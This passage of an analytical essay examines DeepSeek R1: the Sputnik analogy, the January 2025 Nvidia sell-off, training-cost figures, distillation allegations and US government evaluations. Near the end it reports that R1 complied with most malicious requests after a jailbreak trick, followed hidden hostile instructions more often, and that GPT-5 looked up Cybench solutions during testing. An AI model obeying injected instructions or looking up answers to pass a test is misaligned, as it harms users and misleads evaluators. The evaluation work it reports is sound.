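Sputnik was also a first, while R1 nearly matched something that OpenAI was already selling. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), given to a House hearing in April, called the label "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading", since DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. That figure comes from comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't directly measure R1's distance from o1. Fist overstates the Soviet achievement when he describes Sputnik as a dramatic leap in capability. The Soviets had the more powerful rocket, but the Americans could have launched first and chose a slower route. In both cases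 the two countries were closer in capability than shocked Americans feared.

The comparison fits worst on secrecy. Belief in a missile gap lasted for years because Americans could not count Soviet missiles. Anyone could download R1 and test it within hours, so an exaggerated belief about its abilities should have been much easier to correct. But openness did not prevent the surprise. Fist pointed out that Washington was caught off guard even though DeepSeek had published its research. The Soviets had also announced repeatedly that they would launch a satellite, and American Heritage quotes a historian who called Sputnik astonishing "only for the uninformed", a group that included much of Congress.

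Sputnik had a much more direct military meaning than R1, because the same type of rocket could carry a satellite or a bomb. R1 was a commercial product, and the first Americans it hurt were shareholders. Thierer replied that AI is useful to armies as well as businesses. That is true, but it describes a general capability, not a weapon aimed at anyone. Based on this difference alone, we should expect a weaker push for military spending than after Sputnik.

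DeepSeek also trained its models on American chips, whereas the Soviets built their rocket with their own technology. In 1957 Washington had little to withhold, so it could respond mainly by doing more itself. In 2025 it could also try to slow China down, and Fist called export controls the main obstacle to Chinese parity. An alarmed government had a cheaper option than a new NASA, so the lack of an Apollo-sized programme is weak evidence that Washington was calm.

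### The argument over the label

*What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, by Huw Roberts for the British defence institute RUSI, finds "few meaningful parallels" between the two events. Roberts reserves the term for a case where China surpasses the United States, either by using AI better across its economy or by succeeding with a different kind of AI. R1 clearly doesn't meet that standard, but the standard is demanding, and the missile gap shows that a rival can cause alarm without being ahead. In The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*, the entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argued that America was not fundamentally lagging as it had been in 1957, but he still called for an "Apollo Program for AI".

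Thierer's case for the label is partly about pace. Within two months of R1's release, Alibaba and Tencent had announced models they said were even better. "My worst fears came true," Thierer told the April hearing. Goodrich, who thought it too early to judge the label, said that Americans had believed they were two years ahead and that the lead now looked more like three to six months. This shift is the best argument for the comparison, because Sputnik's main effect was also on what Americans believed about their position.

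Alex Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, thought the Sputnik comparison was imprecise and probably too weak. Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wanted light regulation, which would suit a firm that invests in technology start-ups. Here is what five of these commentators wanted Washington to do.

| | Was R1 a Sputnik moment? | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| FDD | Yes | Tighten chip controls, produce more energy |
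| Thierer | Yes | Reduce rules on American AI; containment won't work |
| Rampell | Roughly, and perhaps more | Light regulation, open models |
| Fist | No | Keep chip controls, fund research and government expertise |
| The Hill | No | Stricter chip controls, a national research programme |

People who accepted the Sputnik label disagreed about export controls, and two who rejected it wanted to keep or tighten the controls. Thierer's and Rampell's advice fits the competitive reading, while FDD's fits the alarmed one. We can therefore infer almost nothing about escalation from a politician's use of the label unless we also know what the politician proposed.

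Deseret News (2025) argued that an event is a Sputnik moment only if it spurs a nation into action. By that definition, nobody could have known in January 2025 whether R1 was one, and calling it one could not explain what Washington did later.

We can't infer from Sputnik how often a rival's success leads to escalation. It is famous because the American reaction was so large, so using it as a guide means starting with a case where escalation happened. The missile gap adds little independent evidence because it involved the same two countries, the same Soviet rocket and many of the same politicians. The history does show that a president's reassurance can fail, and that a country can spend heavily to close a gap that doesn't exist.

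Science funding rose after Sputnik but faced proposed cuts after DeepSeek-R1. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) funding tripled in the year after Sputnik, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025). In 2025 Trump proposed cutting it by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health's by almost 40 percent. Haley Stevens (2025), the senior Democrat at the April hearing, said a rumoured NSF cut meant "packing it up and going home". Marginal Revolution lists the proposed cuts alongside attacks on universities and obstacles to foreign scientists. Those quarrels are a likelier explanation for the cuts than DeepSeek, so the cuts may not show that American leaders were calm about a rival catching up.

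## What share prices showed: the Nvidia sell-off and the recovery

Nvidia's shares closed at $118.42 on Monday 27 January 2025, down 17.0 percent from Friday. The company lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. The previous record, about $279 billion in September 2024, was also Nvidia's. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) puts the January loss at $593 billion, while a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore puts it at $589 billion. The two figures must be based on slightly different share counts, since the fall in price was the same.

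SOX, an index of semiconductor companies, fell 9.1 percent that day, and the Nasdaq 100, which holds many big technology companies, fell 3.0 percent. Most shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose. The Associated Press counted 351 companies with gains, in a report that the Milwaukee Independent published. The S&P 500 still fell 1.5 percent because a few technology giants make up so much of it.

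Companies that supply AI data centres had the heaviest losses. Carew and colleagues, the Associated Press and Taboga report these price changes for the day.

| Company | Main business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation | electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | chips | −17.0% |
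| Oracle | databases and cloud computing | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | search, AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | software, cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | retail, cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | social media, AI models | +1.9% |
| Apple | phones and computers | more than +3% |

### Why the fall came a week late

DeepSeek released R1 on an American market holiday, and two days later investors were buying AI shares because of Stargate. DeepSeek had already published the training cost that supposedly frightened them, a disputed figure of under $6 million, in December.

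More people knew about R1 by 27 January than when it was released. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, finds that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the release date and kept climbing until 28 January. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's download chart on Sunday 26 January, when the stock market was closed. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, a 2026 study of social-media posts, dates the event to 27 January because awareness of R1 had grown by then.

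Investors may have sensibly waited for outsiders to test a little-known company's claims. They may also have ignored R1 until everyone was talking about it, so that the fall partly reflected excitement. The next day's trading suggests that both played a part. Nvidia rose 8.8 percent to $128.86, according to *Stock Market Update* (2025), recovering 43 percent of the previous day's loss. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that analysts called the reaction overdone, but most of Nvidia's loss remained after the rebound.

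Some of the fall also reversed the rally that followed the Stargate announcement. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group helping to fund Stargate, lost 8.3 percent, which took its shares back toward their earlier price.

### How an event study works

A share can fall because of news about the company or because the whole market is falling. Economists use an event study to separate the two. They estimate from past prices how strongly a share usually follows the market, work out what it should have done on the day, and subtract:

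abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In the simplest version, the expected return is the market's return multiplied by the share's sensitivity to the market, known as beta. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Nvidia's beta was 2, so that it usually moved twice as far as the S&P 500. The index fell by 1.5 percent, so the expected return was −3.0 percent and the abnormal return was

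−17.0 − (−3.0) = −14.0 percentage points.

This figure is slightly too small because Nvidia was itself a large part of the index. If Nvidia made up 6 percent of the S&P 500 (another illustrative figure), it accounted for about 1 point of the index's 1.5-point fall. The other companies together fell by about 0.5 percent, and Nvidia's abnormal return against them was about −16 points.

The choice of event window, the days over which to add up abnormal returns, matters more. A short window may miss investors who react slowly, and a long one includes the effects of other news. Abnormal returns exclude only what moved the market as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of R1 from that of Stargate if both affected the same companies in the same week.

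Zhao's preliminary draft is a proper event study of the episode, covering six trading days from 21 to 28 January. Its formula for expected returns also allows for the usual differences between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. Zhao first measured how often each American company had mentioned generative AI to investors in 2023 and 2024. Among companies that use AI rather than sell it, those that had mentioned it most gained 1.2 percent relative to the rest. Zhao puts that gain at roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. It was larger for companies short of money and for those with secrets to protect, which makes sense if the attraction was a cheap model they could run on their own computers.

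Zhao also found an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent among AI's suppliers, which were seven technology giants plus American makers of computers and electronics. That figure isn't comparable with Nvidia's one-day loss, because it covers a period that includes both the Stargate announcement and the rebound of 28 January. The gains among AI's users did not reverse over the following month, and Zhao found no such gains in the days before the release or among companies that had talked a lot about tariffs. Investors seem to have lowered their profit expectations for AI's suppliers and raised them for its customers.

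### R1 and Kimi K3 compared

Taboga compares the R1 sell-off with the one that followed Kimi K3, which also performed nearly as well as the best American models but sold at an ordinary price. If investors mainly feared a Chinese competitor, the same companies' shares should have fallen both times.

Taboga measured each change from the close on the first day of the window to the close on the last, so the R1 window is one trading day long and the K3 window is two.

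| | R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Event window | 24–27 January | 15–17 July |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
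| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost exactly the same amount after R1 and K3. Suppliers of computing power lost the most after R1, whereas the biggest losers after K3 were Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that sell models much like Moonshot's. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models, but they have large businesses elsewhere, and their shares hardly fell.

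Taboga concludes that R1 provided new information about how much computing AI needs, while K3 showed that another company could supply a leading model at the usual price.

These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not estimate how much of them either model caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Because other news may have pushed prices either way, Taboga warns against treating even the full declines as upper limits on the effect. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures deserve less weight because they come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges.

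The comparison also can't show whether R1 would have hurt Zhipu and MiniMax just as badly, because neither had listed shares in January 2025. The contrast for Nvidia is more reliable, and it grows after adjusting for the market's fall. With the same illustrative beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14.0 points for R1 and −1.6 for K3, and the K3 figure is well within normal two-day variation.

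### Chip demand or national power?

The market moves are hard to explain as a bet against the United States. Shares in American power companies fell by more than a fifth, while those of Meta and Amazon, which compete directly with Chinese technology companies, rose. ASML, a Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, fell by 7 percent. Investors also bought American government bonds, which lowered the ten-year yield by about a tenth of a percentage point, although the dollar fell against the yen and the Swiss franc.

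Expected demand for computing explains the pattern much better. If a good model needs far fewer chips, chipmakers sell less, data centres need less equipment, and power companies lose customers that investors had expected them to have. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, made this argument to Reuters that day. Meta buys chips and gives its own models away, so it could gain from cheaper methods and had less to lose from a free competitor.

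*AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) instead attributed the fall to worry about "Western AI dominance". The falls in Alphabet and Microsoft shares give this some support, but both fell much less than Vistra. A cheap Chinese model threatens Alphabet's models and those of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested.

Investors might also have expected an alarmed Washington to tighten export controls, which would cut Nvidia off from its Chinese customers. That could explain some of Nvidia's fall, but not the fall in power companies' shares, since those companies sell no electricity to China. If investors had expected Washington to pay for a huge AI build-up, as it paid for missiles after Sputnik, chip and power shares should have held up better. Few investors seem to have expected such a build-up, at least not one large enough to replace the lost demand.

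### Demand for chips kept growing

Nvidia's revenue rose 86 percent, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. The forecast behind the sell-off, that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, was wrong over that period.

Several people had said so at the time, usually citing the Jevons paradox. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recounts how the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines made power from coal cheaper, so people used more coal. CSIS applied the idea to R1 within weeks and predicted that demand for AI chips would keep growing. Taboga calls what followed "Jevons paradox in practice".

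Cheaper use nearly always raises use, but the paradox needs more than that. Suppose that a new method halves the chip time behind each token and that the price halves too. If people then use twice as many tokens, the demand for chips is unchanged, and it grows only if use more than doubles. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Total chip demand rises if the elasticity is above 1. If it stays constant while efficiency improves by a factor of k, chip demand is multiplied by

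k^(elasticity − 1).

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the short-run elasticity just above 1 and saw "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". If it were 1.1, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would raise the demand for chips by only 26 percent. Efficiency would have had to improve about 500-fold in a year to produce Nvidia's 86 percent increase. In a later version of the paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly a thousandfold in all. With an elasticity of 1.1, even that would only double chip demand.

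Demand may respond more to price in the long run, because companies take time to build products around a cheap model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the AI marketplace OpenRouter, finds demand fairly insensitive to price overall, but finds some sign of the Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people started using for many more tasks.

By Taboga's estimates, AI use through OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. The share held by closed models from four leading American laboratories fell from 64 to 23 percent, but use of those models grew almost fortyfold. However, OpenRouter carries only about 2 percent of the world's AI traffic, and part of its growth may come from customers who switched from other services.

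Much besides price also changed. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, find that AI agents, which use outside tools and carry out multi-step tasks, grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Agents use a lot of tokens, and people may want them because they have become good enough to do real work. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a 2026 paper that uses the period around DeepSeek's release to isolate the effect of price, could not establish whether cheaper models make developers use more tokens per request. Yet requests from coding agents grew from 41,000 tokens to 118,000 between March and October 2026.

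Buyers also spent much of the saving on better models. At a seminar hosted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Fradkin reported that the average price people paid stayed fairly flat while the price of any given level of performance fell. Some of the chip orders were also unrelated to R1. On the Friday before the crash, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had announced plans to invest up to $65 billion in 2025.

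So the Jevons effect probably explains some of the rise in chip sales, and better models and earlier investment plans explain much of the rest. Efficiency did not shrink the chip market, but that doesn't show it was the main reason the market grew.

### What prices can say about leaders

The sell-off gave politicians a dramatic number to quote, but that number reflected how much profit investors expected Nvidia to make, and what hurts Nvidia can help the country. Zhao's results suggest that cheaper AI is good for most American companies, even when it hurts Nvidia. A military danger might barely affect Nvidia's share price unless it changed how many chips the company could sell.

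Investors' behaviour in January 2025 is closest to the competitive reading, in which R1 was a commercial shock with winners and losers. But investors had no reason to ask whether parity makes a race between governments less worth winning. An official could agree with them about chip demand and be either calm or alarmed about China.

The number may still have affected what leaders said, but the app's sudden popularity could have too. The political response to K3 is a partial test, because the S&P 500 fell just as far that time while Nvidia fell much less.

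Nvidia's shares can plunge without a new Chinese model. They fell further over five days in November 2026 than in the DeepSeek crash. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) blames a board investigation into the chief executive, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation. By 28 November the shares had lost 26 percent in a month, although the company's latest quarterly revenue was up 103 percent from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026). If Nvidia's share price were the measure of the race with China, that month would have been worse for America than the arrival of R1.

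## How much R1 cost to train, and how close it was to American models

The training cost behind the January sell-off, just under $6 million, was DeepSeek's estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips to train V3, the general-purpose model it later turned into R1, not the cost of R1 itself. Many people compared that figure with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, but it covered chip time for one model, while data centres can be used to train and run many.

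### What the $5.576 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the training cost by multiplying the total hours the chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia made the H800 so that it could sell to China while complying with export controls.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
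|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning into a chat model | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The run used 2,788,000 chip-hours, which took about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $8.4 million.

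The estimate leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, data collection, and the purchase of the chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 for each chip and its share of a server, buying 2,048 of them would cost $61 million, eleven times the estimate, though the buyer could reuse them for the next model.

DeepSeek did not disclose a training cost for R1 itself until September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. That total consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for preparing example answers and $82,000 for R1's own training. TechSpot's headline, *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, is misleading because R1 could not exist without V3. Training both cost $5.87 million, of which the reasoning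 training was only 5 percent.

### Do the numbers add up?

V3's cost fits what engineers know about models of its size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, so V3 needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's analyst calculated that DeepSeek's chips could complete the training run in the reported time while running at only 23 percent of their theoretical speed. The analyst found no sign of underreporting and was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas relating a model's size to the computation it needs, and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the published weights, but both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training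 data.

OpenAI later used a similar amount of chip time to train gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for the model.

The cost of R1's reasoning training is harder to verify. In January 2025 an Epoch AI analyst guessed about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. The analyst assumed about 65,000 answers per training step, whereas the revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives 512 for R1-Zero. With so many fewer answers, the cost should have been far lower than even DeepSeek's figure, unless the answers were much longer or the chips much less efficient than the analyst assumed, so the guess came fairly close partly by luck. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax put the same stage of training for its M1 model at $530,000, which makes DeepSeek's figure at least plausible.

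In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and used them for trading and serving customers as well as research. If so, V3's training used about 0.6 percent of what those chips could do in a year. The $5.576 million figure for that training and the $1.6 billion figure for the servers could both be right.

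The SemiAnalysis estimate is much less certain than its precision suggests. Patel and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the chip count, and on hardware spending they were "confident" only that it exceeded $500 million.

For American models, Taboga cites estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The estimates are $79 million in computing costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

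| Amount | What it measures | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip rent for V3's final training | DeepSeek |
| $0.294 million | Chip rent for turning V3 into R1 | DeepSeek |
| about $6 million | Chip rent for both together | Epoch AI |
| $79 million | Computing for GPT-4's training | Stanford AI Index |
| $170 million | Computing for Llama 3.1's training | Stanford AI Index |
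| $1.6 billion | All of DeepSeek's servers, for every purpose | Patel and colleagues |

The figures for V3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 measure nearly the same thing, and they show that V3 cost about one fourteenth as much to train as GPT-4 and one thirtieth as much as Llama 3.1. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek's servers should instead be compared with a company's whole investment in AI, such as the $65 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2025 alone. DeepSeek looks cheap on that comparison too.

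### How much of the saving was normal

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, as researchers find better methods and chips improve. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then

expected cost = earlier model's cost ÷ r^(months between the models ÷ 12).

Fist told Congress that progress was about fourfold a year. Patel and colleagues cite the same rate, and report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued it was faster and could reach tenfold.

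Fist compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had finished training about eight months earlier and had cost about ten times as much. If costs fall fourfold a year, they should drop by a factor of 4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5 in eight months. If they fall tenfold a year, the factor is about 4.6. V3 was therefore between two and four times cheaper than expected. Fist concluded that it "wasn't too far off" the trend, which is generous, since a tenfold saving should have taken 20 months at the fourfold rate.

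The choice of comparison model matters even more than the rate. The predictions below apply the trend to V3 from three starting points. The Claude figure is V3's cost multiplied by ten, and the intervals for GPT-4 and Llama run from each model's release to V3's.

| Earlier model | Its cost | Months before V3 | Expected cost at 4× a year | Expected cost at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $79 million | 21 | $7 million | $1.4 million |
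| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $56 million | 8 | $22 million | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 | $170 million | 5 | $95 million | $65 million |

V3's $5.6 million training cost looks ordinary with GPT-4 as the baseline, although V3 was the better model, and astonishing with Llama 3.1 as the baseline. But Llama 3.1 was an expensive way to reach its level of performance. It uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. Even a smaller Llama 3 model took about twice as much computation to train as V3 and performed much worse, which Epoch AI's analyst attributed to design improvements that the Llama model lacked.

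Claude is the fairest of the three comparisons because it performed about as well as V3. But Anthropic has not published Claude's training cost, and the tenfold ratio depends on an outside estimate of the computation. If the interval between the two models was a year instead of eight months, a tenfold annual fall in costs would explain the whole saving.

All of this concerns V3. OpenAI did not publish the cost of training o1, so outsiders cannot calculate how much R1 saved by comparison. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had caught up with o1 quickly because training for reasoning was new and large gains were still cheap. They expected competitors to take longer to match each other as companies spent more on this training.

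The trend argument makes R1 less alarming in one respect. If matching last year's best performance gets much cheaper every year, a follower will regularly do it on a small budget, and the leader can use the same savings to train a better model. The trend does not explain the remaining factor of two to four. DeepSeek published its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy the improvements almost immediately.

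### Did DeepSeek use restricted chips?

Alexandr Wang, founder of the American data company Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. Mercer and colleagues record the claim without supporting evidence. Patel and colleagues thought people had confused 50,000 Hopper chips with 50,000 H100s. They estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, plus orders for many H20s, a chip Nvidia could still sell in China at the time.

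Only the H100s point to a possible breach of the export rules. H800s were legal until Washington also banned them in October 2023, and SemiAnalysis attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster mainly to slow export controls.

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Calculations of V3's computing needs support this fairly well, since the run did not require a secret stock of better chips. They cannot establish what other chips DeepSeek owned or which it used for earlier experiments, but the evidence for a large illegal stockpile is weak.

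### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

OpenAI complained on 29 January that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Mercer and colleagues noted in February that no further analysis or confirmation had followed. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, which would break OpenAI's terms of service.

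The charge matters to the question of cost as well as ethics. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that training on another company's outputs could improve a model while using fewer resources. If DeepSeek did this, OpenAI paid for part of its progress.

DeepSeek answered in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, writing that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. The company admitted that some of those pages contained "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but it denied adding any such text on purpose in the final phase of the base model's training. TechSpot reports that DeepSeek also defended distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper to use.

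This reply is believable, because OpenAI's answers were all over the web by 2024, but it covers only the training of the base model. Deliberate copying would have been most useful later, when DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on a smaller set of chosen answers.

The case that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from o1 is weaker. OpenAI hid o1's chain of reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply collect it. R1-Zero also had no worked examples to imitate. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used the same kind of training on a small Chinese model with just 8,000 mathematics problems, and Mercer and colleagues report that its AIME contest score rose from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. The experiment shows that R1's main method doesn't need access to o1, though it doesn't rule out help from OpenAI's outputs, which the small model's original training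 data could also have contained.

The public evidence suggests that DeepSeek's models learned something indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may also have deliberately copied ordinary answers, but there is little reason to think that R1's reasoning ability came from such copying. OpenAI may have had records of suspicious use that would change this assessment, but it did not publish them in January.

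### How far behind was DeepSeek?

R1 performed about as well as o1, but OpenAI had already announced results for o3, a considerably stronger model. Patel and colleagues also pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Google had published only three test scores for it, so any comparison with R1 was incomplete. They wrongly complained that DeepSeek omitted tests on which R1 did not lead; DeepSeek published several on which o1 was ahead.

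Epoch AI's analyst estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in training efficiency. That estimate, like Fist's, rests mainly on V3. The gap between R1 and o1 was shorter, with R1 released about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

The first detailed government test did not appear until 30 September 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation. It compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests of capability, security and political bias. Some of the scores are below, in percent. CAISI republished them in December alongside those of a newer Chinese model.

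| Test | Subject | R1 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | hacking contests | 16.7 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench | attacks on software flaws | 26.7 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software faults | 25.4 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 72.6 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
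| OTIS-AIME 2025 | contest mathematics | 58.3 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

V3.1 was close to the American models in science and general knowledge, beat Claude Opus 4 in mathematics, and was far behind in hacking. The comparison is weak evidence of where R1 stood in January, because CAISI tested R1 against models from later in 2025 and left out o1.

CAISI's results provide a check on DeepSeek's own numbers for R1. CAISI measured 72.6 on GPQA, slightly above the 71.5 that DeepSeek reported, but only 25.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 49.2. CAISI later said that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' because it uses different instructions, software tools and limits on a model's output. These differences may have lowered R1's score especially sharply, since DeepSeek admitted that R1 could not use tools.

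CAISI found three Cybench attempts in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, but none in which R1 had. This may have raised GPT-5's score. The test had 40 tasks, so even with a single attempt at each, the lookups could have added at most 7.5 points, much less than GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

More surprisingly, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini. The figure compares what users pay to complete a task, so it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million. It also depends heavily on comparing V3.1 with a single cheap American model. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI acknowledged the limits of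 its cost comparison and called its findings preliminary.

DeepSeek did much worse on CAISI's security tests. When CAISI used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. R1 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in the material it was working on. CAISI ran the downloaded weights without the extra filters in DeepSeek's service. That is the right test for a company running R1 on its own computers, but the danger may be lower for someone using DeepSeek's app.

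Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". According to the same announcement, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick used the capability gap to reassure Americans about the AI race, and he used the security flaws to warn them against foreign models.

### The 2026 test and the eight-month gap

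CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. To reach a single number from nine tests, it gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, much as examiners do with students and questions. On CAISI's scale, the chance that a model solves a task is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400)).

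V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it scored 44 percent to Opus's 60 percent on PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps private. Developers can't train on private questions, which makes such a test a valuable check, but outsiders can't examine them for flaws.

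CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which protects against picking tests that favour American models. But it weighted five subjects equally, even though two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each. V4 Pro did badly on both, and CAISI had to estimate its hacking score from a sample of the tasks. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would make the gap shorter than eight months.

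The cost comparison also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose, on five of seven tests, and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. As of December 2026, NIST, which houses CAISI, listed no later evaluation of a DeepSeek model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this other Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as an American model from six months earlier.

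Fist estimated that V3 was eight months behind American models, and CAISI estimated the same for V4 Pro, though their methods differ too much to prove that the gap stayed constant. The estimates suggest that DeepSeek kept pace as American models improved but did not overtake them. That is reassuring to someone who fears a Chinese lead, but not to someone who thinks that only an American lead of several years would be safe.

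### What each answer implied for policy

Chips still mattered, even though R1's low training cost seemed to show that parity was cheap and chip controls were futile. DeepSeek needed thousands of chips, and a company with ten times as many could use the same methods to run more experiments and train a larger model. Mercer and colleagues suggested that American restrictions might even have encouraged Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to do more with less.

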